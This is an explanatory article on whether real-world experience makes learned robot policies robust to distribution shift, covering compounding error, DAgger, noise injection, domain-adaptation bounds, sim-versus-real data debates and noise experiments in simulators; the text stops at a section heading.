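# Does real-world experience make robots more robust? Perception and control under distribution shift

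## What distribution shift does to robots, and the claim about real-world experience

Many robots now learn their behaviour from recorded examples or from practice, whereas earlier robots followed rules written by engineers. A robot that learns usually works best in conditions that resemble its training. Distribution shift is a difference between the training conditions and those in which people later use the robot, such as a different lamp, a heavier cup or a camera that someone has knocked sideways. A robot is brittle if it performs much worse after a change that a person would find small. Many roboticists believe that training in real homes, streets and offices solves this problem.

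Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, tested a robot arm under such changes. A person had remotely steered the arm through ten demonstrations of each of five tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer or dropping plastic fruit into a basket. Under the original lighting and camera angle, the arm then succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. It did just as well with new objects. In one task it had trained only on sweeping a green cylinder across a line, but it could also sweep drinks and cosmetics bottles across. When the experimenters cut the light from about 300 lux to 27, it succeeded in 46 trials, and all the extra failures came in the sweeping task. When they turned the camera by about 13 degrees, it succeeded in only 11 of 50 trials and failed every time at pressing the button and placing the fruit.

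Ten trials per task give only rough estimates. By the study's confidence intervals, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. Chance may therefore explain part of the loss in dim light, but it cannot explain the loss in the camera test.

Ten demonstrations are also very few, but *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used more than 115,000 and found the same weak spot. Under familiar conditions, a mobile robot picked up the object named in its instructions in 91.7% of trials. New backgrounds lowered that to 88.9%, new lighting to 83.3% and unfamiliar clutter to 80.6%. Success fell to 52.8% with patterned paper on the table, and to 45.8% when the robot's head, which carries its cameras, was at a different angle. The head had been at the same angle in every demonstration,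 while the backgrounds had varied a good deal, so the variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

Varying the camera during training helps, up to a point. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot trained on a mixture of camera views succeeded at a headphone-stand task in only 5 of 30 trials from new viewpoints. A method that pushes the robot towards the same action whatever the view raised this to 14. The same method succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, which is large and can only move one way. Headphones need fine alignment, and the robot misjudges depth from an unfamiliar angle.

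### How a robot gets its behaviour

A policy is the learned rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations, often from a person steering the robot remotely. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely.

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks things, so much of it takes place in a simulator, a program that computes what the robot's sensors would register and how objects would move. No simulator gets all of this right. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical world that makes behaviour learned in simulation fail on a real robot. A common remedy is domain randomization, which randomly varies the simulator's colours, lighting, friction and object weights during training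 in the hope that the physical world will fall within the range covered.

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot recordings. The internet data include many objects and words that no robot recording contains, but they don't fix the model's sensitivity to camera position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) explains that these models work from flat images with no explicit information about where the camera is, so they tend to overfit to the viewpoints in their training data. The viewpoint becomes what roboticists call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not in general. A red tablecloth could also become a shortcut if it appeared in every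 demonstration of fetching a cup.

Engineers can also design a robot to respond to distribution shift while it is in use. In online adaptation, the robot changes its behaviour in response to the conditions it meets, as when a walking robot shortens its stride on ice. Fallback is what the robot does when it can no longer do its task safely, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person for help.

### What can change

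To say that a robot faced distribution shift leaves open what shifted. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. The world is in a state *s*, the sensors deliver an observation *o*, the policy picks an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a reward *r* measures how well the step served the task. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors, which for a policy without memory one can write as

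p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

and a shift requires a change in the mechanism behind at least one of them.

The distribution of starting states, p(s), changes when the cup begins behind the kettle instead of beside it. The turned camera changed p(o | s), because the image was different even though the cup and the arm were in their usual places. The physical dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), change when the robot gives the same push to a heavier cup. The reward changes, and with it the task, when the owner wants the cups upside down. Finally, p(a | o) changes if the policy runs differently in use than it did in training, for example because engineers compressed the network to fit a smaller onboard computer. Any of these changes can happen between training and use or while the robot is working, as when daylight fades.

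The division matters because robustness to one change is poor evidence of robustness to another. When Wibowo and colleagues altered the factors one at a time in a simulated grid world, the ranking of three standard learning algorithms depended on which factor they had altered. Grid worlds are very different from kitchens, but the arm with the turned camera shows that robustness can differ even within a single factor. It coped with dim light but not with a new camera angle, although both changes belong under p(o | s).

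A robot's actions also change the data it receives. A program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next, but an arm that reaches two centimetres too far to the left knocks the cup, and the next image shows a cup where no demonstrator ever left one. The lighting, camera and physics have not changed, so Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a gap in the coverage of the training data, separate from any change in the world. In this problem, usually called compounding error, small mistakes carry the robot into situations missing from its training data, where it makes larger ones. If a policy has a 1% chance of straying from the demonstrated path at each step, it has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without straying, and further mistakes become more likely after the first.

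### Where the claim comes from

The idea that robots need the real world predates most robots that learn. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1990) used it to criticize the artificial intelligence of his day, in which a vision system was supposed to describe the world as a set of named objects and a reasoning program would plan from that description. Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must ground its representations in the physical world through its own sensors and motors. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so a robot should sense it often and rely less on a stored model.

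His group at MIT built robots on this plan. One of them, Herbert, went into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. Its arm began to search when sensors on the wheels registered that the robot had stopped, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. No part of Herbert signaled to another that it had found a can, so a person could hand it one and it would carry on as though it had found the can itself. Another of the group's programs followed moving objects with two unreliable vision routines, switching from one to the other as each failed. It was able to follow a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook across a grey carpet.

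These machines coped with some changes in their surroundings, but engineers had written their behaviours by hand, without using training data. Brooks's argument was about where to build and test a robot and how often it should consult its sensors. The claim that a policy will be more robust if its training data come from real places needs separate evidence.

People at Brooks's talks would bet that some change to the environment would make the robot do the wrong thing. He called this "puzzlitis", the habit of judging a system by the most obscure case one can think of. He argued that designing for such cases makes a system more complex and therefore less robust overall, and that designers should instead be guided by the puzzles that arise naturally. This is a fair response to contrived puzzles, but it doesn't justify a policy that fails when someone moves the camera. Cameras get knocked and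 lamps get replaced in any home, so by Brooks's own standard those are the right tests. In a later essay, he distinguished a research demonstration, where the designers help the robot through, from a product, which has to work for a customer with nobody from the company in the room.

Rodney Brooks warned two years after *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that programs which worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on physical ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently. The case for simulators was largely practical. Physical robots' batteries run down, their parts break under constant use, and somebody has to put the robot back at its starting point after every trial. Roozbeh Mottaghi of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* that reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, which can take years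 on a physical robot. In simulation, thousands of agents can practise at once in thousands of slightly different rooms. Brooks's warning also proved too strong, since in 2018 OpenAI trained a physical robot hand to manipulate a cube entirely in simulation.

Other researchers collected data outside the laboratory. Some put low-cost arms in people's homes to practise grasping. Others gave people a portable gripper with a camera, so they could record demonstrations anywhere without a robot. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the ways to gather real-world data at scale. The survey also finds that more data has not yet improved robot learning as reliably as it has improved language models, and attributes this mainly to the cost of physical data and the limits of simulation. Researchers disagree about how far cheaper substitutes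 can stand in for a robot's own data. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, has argued that they cannot replace it.

The most ambitious recent version of the claim is called embodied AI. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, contrast language models, which learn from static datasets that engineers curate, with agents that act on their surroundings and learn from the reaction. They root the idea in embodied cognition, the view in philosophy and cognitive science that mind and body are deeply coupled, and count Brooks among its early advocates within artificial intelligence. The best-known evidence they cite is a 1963 experiment in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another rode passively. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. If the finding applies to machines at all, it supports learning from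 the results of one's own actions. It doesn't show that real or varied surroundings help, because both kittens had the same surroundings.

Paolo and colleagues go on to say that the focus of development should move from data to simulators. Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and later turned to embodied AI, similarly told Quanta Magazine that embodiment means interacting with an environment, with or without a physical body. The article reports that one agent became nearly 12% more accurate at detecting objects by interacting with a virtual world. Whether interaction helps is therefore a separate question from whether it has to happen in the real world.

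### What "real-world exposure" contains

Real-world exposure means training on experience from places that nobody set up for that purpose. It usually provides four things together, and an experiment that compares "real" with "artificial" data changes all four at once.

Variety is the range of conditions in the data, such as different kitchens, cups and lamps. Noise is random disturbance within the same conditions, such as a grainy image or a wheel that slips. The two are easy to confuse because both make data look messy, but a thousand grainy images of one cup add no variety. Faithfulness is how closely the data resemble the place where the robot will be used. A year of recordings in a single kitchen is very faithful to that kitchen but has little variety. A simulator with random wallpaper has plenty of variety but may not resemble any real kitchen. Experience of the robot's own mistakes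 is the obvious remedy for compounding error, but collecting data in the real world does not guarantee it. A person who walks through fifty homes with a portable gripper collects varied and fairly faithful data, but the recordings include none of the robot's errors because the robot was not there.

"Curated data", the other side of the comparison, can mean staged data or filtered data. Staged data come from a laboratory or another scene that someone set up for recording. Xie and colleagues observe that most robot data are collected this way, in scenes that researchers design and control, so they lack ordinary variations such as a different background. Filtered data, which can come from any source, are what remains after someone removes poor or redundant examples. Staging and filtering are independent, since recordings from real homes can be heavily filtered and a laboratory can keep every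 failed attempt. Evidence that data from real homes work better than data from a staged table is therefore not evidence against filtering. However, filtering can remove part of the benefit of real-world experience if it discards the robot's mistakes.

A fair test of any one of the four must hold the other three constant, along with the amount of data and the learning method. The natural measure is a zero-shot test, in places or on objects absent from the training data.

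| Part of exposure | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | From the same number of recordings, a policy does better in new places if the recordings span more places | Recordings from many places do no better than recordings from a few |
| Noise | Random disturbance, added to the same scenes, reduces the loss under a shift | The loss stays the same, or success drops everywhere |
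| Faithfulness | Data from places like the place of use beat equally varied data from elsewhere | Equally varied staged or simulated data do as well |
| Own mistakes | Recordings of the robot's errors and recoveries help more than the same number of flawless demonstrations | Flawless demonstrations from the same places do as well |

How a study reports its results also matters. A policy that fails half the time in both familiar and new conditions shows no drop in performance, but it is still unreliable. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* sensibly reports three results for its camera trials: the success rate under the new conditions, the drop from the familiar ones, and the number of tasks that improved. The number of improved tasks is useful because a single easy task can raise the average, and tasks differ in difficulty. Handling a laptop lid,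 for example, is much easier than handling a pair of headphones.

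## What theory says about varied and noisy experience

The robot's own mistakes have the most definite theory of the four parts of real-world exposure. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much compounding errors can harm a policy that learns only by copying.

### How small errors grow

Take a task of T steps and a policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε whenever it is in a situation the expert would also have reached. Each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst outcome). The robot's first mistake falls on any given step with probability at most ε. At worst, the robot never finds its way back, and the mistake costs 1 on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over the T steps on which the first mistake could fall gives at most T × ε × T, so

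J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the expected total cost of the robot's policy and J(π*) is that of the expert's.

In the earlier example, with ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the chance of finishing without a mistake was 0.99^100, or 37%. The bound is 100, which is uninformative because the robot can't lose more than 100 steps anyway. A direct calculation shows that if the first mistake ruins every step from then on, the robot loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average (the match with the 37% is a coincidence of these values). If it could recover immediately from each mistake, it would lose an average of one step.

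The effect of the square in the formula is easier to see at lower error rates. With ε = 0.001, a robot that never recovers loses about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length almost quadruples the loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, since on some problems copying does as badly as the bound allows. In an example they cite, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. The program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. By their formula, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions when it has to use its own previous predictions instead.

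More demonstrations reduce ε, but if they show only an expert doing the task well, they leave out the situations in which the robot will need help.

Ross and his two co-authors proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect those missing examples. An expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns to copy the demonstrations. The robot then runs this policy, mistakes included, while the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The labelled states are added to the demonstrations, a new policy learns from all the data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend time in situations a better one would never reach.

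After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the best available policy's error rate on the states the robot itself reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows with T instead of T². In the running example, ignoring the constant, the expected loss is one step in a hundred when u = 1 and five in a hundred when u = 5.

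The improvement depends on u. If a robot nudges a cup to one side, it can reach a little further, so u is small. If it knocks the cup off the table, even an expert can't complete the task, so u is as large as the number of steps remaining and the bound returns to T²ε. Experience of mistakes is therefore most valuable where mistakes are reversible. The error rate in the new formula may also be higher than in the original, because the robot's own states are messier than the expert's and it can be harder for a policy to act correctly in them.

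DAgger needs the robot's own mistakes, but these can happen in simulation. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. In Mario, the expert was a planning program, which could label more states than a person would have the patience for. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) observes that DAgger switches control between policy and expert from one step to the next, which may make it hard for a human expert to give demonstrations. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over.

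### Why robots have it worse than game players

The T²ε bound counts mistakes, which suits a policy that chooses among a few discrete actions. A robot arm chooses how far to move. If the expert moved 31.4 millimetres, the policy will almost never choose exactly 31.4, so a strict count would mark it wrong at nearly every step. The arm's performance depends on whether these small deviations shrink or grow.

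Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitating robot's errors can grow exponentially. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, an error of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after a hundred steps, though in practice the robot would collide with something well before that. If each step instead multiplies the deviation by 0.9, the robot can add a millimetre of error at every step and never be more than a centimetre off.

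The proof shows that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of a nudge dies away on its own, and not just in an unstable one, such as a pole balanced on a fingertip. Simchowitz and his co-authors imagine two possible worlds, each with an expert who keeps that world steady but would destabilize the other. The robot can't tell which world it is in because the demonstrations from both are too similar. Whatever it learns to do, it therefore risks reacting to its own small errors in a way that enlarges them.

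This is a worst case, and demonstrating it required constructing a peculiar system. In a simulation of that system, a policy that did nothing started out worse than the learned policies but ended up better than all of them. The theorem for stable systems also covers only fairly simple policies, whose actions change smoothly with the current state and involve at most a fixed amount of randomness. The result for unstable systems has no such restriction, so no algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential growth.

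One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of movements and carries it out without taking new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long sequences stop the exponential growth of error if the system is stable on its own. Many robot arms roughly meet this condition, because a low-level controller pulls the hand towards whatever position the policy sets. The result is in tension with Brooks's advice that a robot should sense the world often, because each observation gives a learned policy another chance to overreact to its own error.

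The other remedy is more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary copying works if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path, even where the system would be unstable without the expert. This is the theoretical case for noise, since perfect demonstrations don't spread out.

### Noise in the demonstrations

In 2017, Laskey and colleagues proposed DART, a method that creates this spread on purpose. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) explains that DART adds noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the recordings cover states the robot would reach if its own actions were slightly off. For example, while a person steers the arm towards a cup, the software jolts the arm, and the person steers it back. The recording then includes a small error and its correction before the robot has acted by itself.

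Zhang and his co-authors developed a theory for a simple version of this. If the expert would choose the action π*(x) in state x, the robot executes π*(x) + σz, where z is a random jolt and σ sets its size. But the recorded label is π*(x), without the jolt, so that the policy doesn't have to learn from partly random labels.

A second condition is that some of the demonstrations must contain no noise. Jolts shift the expert's path, and a policy that learns only from shifted paths reproduces the shift. The paper describes two experts that a single noise-free demonstration would tell apart but that, with high probability, noisy demonstrations would not. Any learner given only noisy demonstrations therefore has a squared error of at least a constant times σ⁴, so doubling the noise level σ multiplies this minimum by 16.

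Adding noise to some of the expert's runs helps most with the errors the robot most needs to correct. If an arm is carrying a tray, a jolt that tilts the tray soon causes a spill unless someone corrects it, while a jolt that pushes it slightly forward hardly matters. Random jolts in every direction therefore produce recordings with a lot of tilting and correction. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes a single batch of data enough, so the expert doesn't have to watch the learner's mistakes round after round, as in DAgger. In their simulations of a running robot, plain noise did about as well as the more elaborate methods once it was large enough, and with a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger or DART.

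The theory requires an expert who recovers from jolts and whose action depends only on the current state. Human demonstrators may not meet the second requirement, since they remember what they were trying to do. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested the method with a scripted expert that also had a memory. Noise raised the success rate in some settings, but it did not clearly reduce the policy's need to carry out long sequences of actions without new observations. The paper notes that the jolts can obscure the expert's intention, since the recorded movements reflect both, and cautions that the experiment is not a clean test of the theory.

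*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* lets the expert demonstrate without jolts. It uses calculations and a simulator to estimate what noise would make the demonstrations cover the states where the robot actually ends up, but the simulator's accuracy then limits the quality of the recoveries.

All of these methods add noise to movement. When a wheel slips, for example, the robot ends up somewhere new and the demonstrator has to bring it back. With sensor noise, such as grain in an image, the robot sees the same place in less detail. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) restates the long-standing result that noise in a model's inputs acts as a regularizer, discouraging the model from relying on fine detail.

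A small example shows the benefit and the price. A robot should correct its position by exactly its distance x from a line, but it measures x plus some noise. If it corrects by w times the measurement, its expected squared error is

(1 − w)²V + w²N

where V is the variance of the true distance and N is the variance of the noise. The best choice is w = V/(V + N). When noise and signal are equally large, the robot should make only half the correction that its sensor suggests. This is sensible if the sensor will be just as noisy in use. If the robot later gets a better sensor, it will keep under-correcting for no reason. Researchers have reported an odder result from simulators, the indoor-training effect, in which agents that trained without noise did better in a noisy test than agents that had trained with it.

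Real homes produce both kinds of noise without anyone adding it. Whether the noise helps depends on whether a competent demonstrator was there to correct the mistakes and whether the sensors will be equally poor later.

### Why ten kitchens beat one

Compounding error can make a robot fail at a task even in an unchanged kitchen, whereas a learned shortcut does no harm until something changes, so the shortcut can go unnoticed throughout training.

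Suppose a robot has to open cupboards, some of which open to the left and some to the right. The side with the hinges reliably indicates the direction. The floor is either wood or tile and does not affect the direction. In the first training kitchen, however, the floor is wood and the cupboard opens to the left, so the rule "left for wood, right for tile" fits every recording made there, and would still fit after ten thousand more.

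If kitchens are independent, the floor rule fits each new one by chance with probability ½, so it fits k kitchens in a row with probability 2^-k. Suppose there are 1,000 useless cues of this kind, such as the floor, the wall colour and the side of the room with the window. About 500 of them will fit the first kitchen, no matter how long the robot practises there. About 250 will fit the first two kitchens, and about one will fit the first ten. Twenty kitchens would reduce a million cues to about one, so the number of kitchens needed grows slowly with the number of cues.

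The calculation explains why the number of places can matter more than the number of recordings, and trials with physical robots have since measured how success grows with the number of training environments. But the calculation holds only if the kitchens are independent. Ten flats in one apartment block may have the same floor, cupboards and lamp over the sink. If the ten kitchens have only two designs between them, about 250 of the 1,000 cues remain.

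It also assumes that each cue is wrong half the time. A cue that holds in 95% of kitchens has a 60% chance of holding in all of the first ten and an 8% chance of holding in all of the first fifty. Even one or two kitchens where the cue fails may not be enough to stop a policy from using it. Training rewards a low average error, so if the hinges are hard to see and the floor is easy, a policy may keep using a floor rule that is right 95% of the time and fail in the remaining homes. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* cites earlier work in which imitation policies relied on irrelevant features that happened to accompany the expert's actions.

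Some cues never vary, such as the head angle in the demonstrations that Xie and colleagues used. Working in a thousand homes might not teach that robot to cope with another angle.

The calculation also holds for simulated kitchens, so a simulator that changes the floor at random would eliminate the floor rule just as quickly. Real kitchens have the advantage of varying in ways no programmer thought of. A simulator can vary things that hardly ever differ in real kitchens, such as the direction of the light, which helps if the robot might one day work by the light of a torch on the floor.

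### How far training carries over

A more general result doesn't require anyone to list the cues. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, bounded the error of a learned rule h in a new setting by the sum of three terms:

error_new(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½d + λ

The first term, error_train(h), is how often the rule is wrong under the training conditions. Engineers measure this one routinely.

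The term ½d measures how different the training setting and the new one are, given the rules the learner can choose from. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate in the training setting and at some rate in the new one, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. The hinge rule and the floor rule always agree in the first kitchen, so training there gives no basis for choosing between them. If they disagree in half of the new kitchens, ½d is at least 0.5 and the bound guarantees very little.

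The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single rule available for the two settings. It is large if no single rule works in both. For example, two taps might look identical but turn in opposite directions. Recordings of both taps will not help a policy whose only input is the picture. It would need more information, such as what happened when it first tried the tap.

Engineers can estimate d by checking how well a program can tell unlabelled images of the new place from the training images. To estimate λ, they would need to know the right actions in the new place, which they usually don't know.

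The theorem concerns single yes-or-no predictions, so it is only a rough guide to a robot that takes many actions in sequence. Still, it may help explain why a small change can have such a large effect. If a policy is wrong on 1% of steps in its training kitchens, and ½d and λ are also 1% each, its error rate in a new kitchen could be as high as 3% per step. At that rate, its chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake would fall from 37% to 5%. The robot would seem brittle, although its individual predictions had become only slightly less reliable.

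In this bound, faithful data make d small directly, because the training setting resembles the place of use. Varied data make d small if they cover something like the new place, but they can also increase λ by including places where the right action differs for no visible reason. The same reasoning applies to the robot's own mistakes if we treat the expert's states as the training setting and the robot's states as the new one. DAgger then reduces d by moving the training data to the states the robot visits, and noise injection reduces it by spreading the data around the expert's path.

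An upper bound can't show that a robot will fail. A policy may happen to have learned the hinge rule even if its data would have allowed the floor rule. The three terms point to possible causes of failure, but the bound is rarely tight enough to predict a success rate.

### When variety makes a robot worse

Domain randomization trains a policy for its average result. If ξ stands for one random setting of friction, weight, lighting and so on, and J_ξ(π) is now the reward that policy π earns under that setting, training looks for the policy with the highest average

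E_ξ[J_ξ(π)]

over all the settings. It does not look for the best policy for any particular setting, and the physical world is one particular setting.

Suppose that cups need a grip of between 5 and 15 newtons, with every value equally likely, and that the loss from a wrong grip is the square of the error. A robot that can't tell how heavy a cup is does best to grip every cup with 10 newtons. Its average loss is then the variance of the required grip, about 8.3. If engineers widen the training range to 0 to 20 newtons as a precaution, the best grip is still 10 newtons, but the average loss rises to 33.3. Doubling the range quadruples the loss, and no amount of training can remove it. An owner whose cups all need 7 newtons doesn't benefit from the wider range, because the robot still grips them with 10.

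In that example the result is mediocre, but it becomes cautious if some errors are worse than others. If dropping a cup is worse than squeezing it too hard, the robot will grip all cups more firmly than most of them need. A walking robot that has trained on both ice and carpet, and can't tell which it is on, may take short, slow steps everywhere. Engineers can increase this caution by training for the worst setting instead of the average one, which protects the robot in rare conditions but makes it perform worse in ordinary ones. When they train for the average, a condition that comes up in 1% of the random settings accounts for only 1% of the score, so a policy can fail there every time and still score very well.

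The compromise is necessary only if the policy can't detect which setting it is in. If it can sense the weight of a cup as it begins to lift and adjust its grip, training on a wide range of cups hurts performance much less. Varied training is therefore a reason to give robots memory and a sense of touch as well as more data. The same argument applies to data from real homes, where cups also differ in weight, although those weights at least fall within a range that robots will encounter.

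### Can substitutes stand in for the real thing?

Sergey Levine's essay "Sporks of AGI" (2025) gives the best-known argument for paying for real-world robot data, even if variety doesn't have to be real and mistakes can be made in a simulator. Levine works at Berkeley and co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for controlling robots. He compares the substitutes for real robot data (simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers) to a spork, which does the jobs of a spoon and a fork but neither of them well.

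He argues that each of these data sources helps only where it overlaps with what the real robot will see and do. A simulator may model an arm's geometry correctly but get the friction wrong. A video of a person cooking shows the purpose of each movement, but the person's hand has five fingers and the robot's may have two. Engineers try to increase the overlap, for instance by making the simulator look more realistic or by hiding the human hand in the video.

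Levine expects substitutes for real data to work less well as models improve, because stronger models are better at distinguishing the two. A model that can tell them apart can learn one behaviour for the simulator and another for the robot, in which case training in the simulator no longer transfers. Engineers could prevent this by withholding the information the model uses to tell them apart, but that would also remove detail it needs to generalize. Substitutes should therefore supplement real data rather than replace it.

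The bound of Ben-David and colleagues offers some support for this. A more flexible learner has more rules to choose from, so the largest disagreement between any two of them, and with it d, can grow but not shrink. The same flexibility can lower λ but not raise it, because the best available rule is at least as good as before. Suppose a simulated cup slides further than a real one. A policy that can't tell the two apart has to push both with the same force, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A policy that can tell them apart can push each correctly and still use what the two cases have in common. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

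In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) examined this directly by training policies to push an object across a table from camera images, using both simulated and real demonstrations, and running more than 800 trials on a physical robot. The successful policies learned to distinguish simulation from reality, as Levine would predict. They still benefited greatly from the simulated data, especially when real data were scarce, and some visible difference between the two sources helped. So telling the sources apart does not by itself make simulated data useless. The benefit leveled off as the simulated data increased, and adding real data raised the level it could reach. This fits the view that simulation is a supplement, though all of these results come from a single task.

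*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which includes work from an internship at Levine's own company, found that models learned more from videos of people after training on a wider range of tasks, scenes and robots. Their internal representations of human and robot data also became more alike as this range increased. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models will represent the two sources separately, at least if "better" means more broadly trained.

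This fits fairly well with what Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He said that large models with enough real data become better at using all other sources. Patel had asked why pilots can learn in simulators if robots can't. Levine answered that a pilot knows the simulator is preparation for flying a real aircraft full of passengers, whereas a model trained on several sources cannot identify which of them matters. He also argued that a learner can rehearse skills and explore alternatives in a world it constructs itself, but that new information about the physical world has to come from outside.

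One commenter called the essay essentially a tautology, since it is self-evident that "the best thing to train on is the thing itself", and said that the interesting question is how much of the real thing a robot needs. The commenter used the essay's own example of learning tennis to argue that a player can develop most of the necessary skill in drills and then move on to strong opponents. Levine replied that quite a few readers had found the essay obvious, but that about half of them thought it was obviously right and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

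The charge of tautology is fair to the slogan, since it is close to true by definition that real data are best, other things being equal. But the argument also includes a prediction that substitutes lose their value as models become stronger, and this could be false. Another commenter, who doubted the prediction, suggested training models on increasingly synthetic data to see whether their performance on the real task drops, and then testing whether better simulators can close the gap as the models grow.

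If a person steers the robot remotely to collect real-world data, the robot learns to solve problems as a person with a remote control would. These data accurately reflect the robot's body and the home, but they contain few of the robot's own mistakes, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to them, however many homes they come from.

In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Brian Heater (2026) reports that Levine still argues that progress now depends on collecting the right real-world data and learning from it efficiently. Joel Jang (2026), an Nvidia researcher giving his personal view, argues in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* that human experience is the only source of data that can grow large enough. Both men work for companies with money at stake in robotics, and their disagreement is partly about prices. An hour of robot data may be worth many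 hours of video and still be a bad purchase if it costs a thousand times as much. With a fixed budget, engineers should keep buying real data as long as it improves the robot more per dollar than the substitute does. Wei and colleagues observed that the gains from simulated data level off, so at some point more of it will add almost nothing at any price. Engineers will have to measure where that point lies for tasks harder than pushing an object across a table.

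## Experiments with noise and variety in simulators

In a simulator, an experimenter can double the noise by changing one number and keep everything else the same, which is impossible in a real kitchen. The experimenter can add variety just as selectively. Simulator experiments can therefore show the effects of noise and variety before a robot has any experience of the physical world.

### The right amount of noise

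In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) asked how much noise a simulator should contain for its results to carry over to a physical robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They built the simulator by measuring how the real sensors and motors responded and fitting equations to the measurements.

They then used artificial evolution to produce neural networks that could drive the robot. The program started with 64 random networks, scored them in simulated trials and bred new networks from the better ones, with small random changes. In half of the runs, networks scored well by driving fast and straight through an arena with obstacles, and in the other half by approaching a desk lamp.

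The simulator had no noise in some runs, the amount measured on the real robot in others, and twice that amount in the rest. Five runs at each noise level for each task produced 30 networks, which the researchers copied to a real Khepera. They scored each network out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched.

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality in simulation | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality in simulation | Lamp: match with reality |
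|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise did best in every column. But the marks are the researchers' own opinions, and there were only five networks per noise level, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Two of the failures are more convincing evidence than the averages, because the researchers could see what had gone wrong.

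One network from the noiseless simulator always turned by exactly 90 degrees, which kept the simulated robot circling the room without a collision. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and, because the network was blind on one side, ran into things.

Another network had come to depend on the doubled noise. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too weak to move it forward. In the simulator, the noise raised both readings often enough to keep the robot going. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

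Engineers therefore cannot add noise freely as a precaution, because a learner can exploit any regularity in the simulator, including its noise. The best noise level in the experiment was the one that matched the real robot, so the result supports accurate simulation as much as it supports adding noise. Jakobi and colleagues caution that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate accurately than many other robots.

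### Domain randomization, step by step

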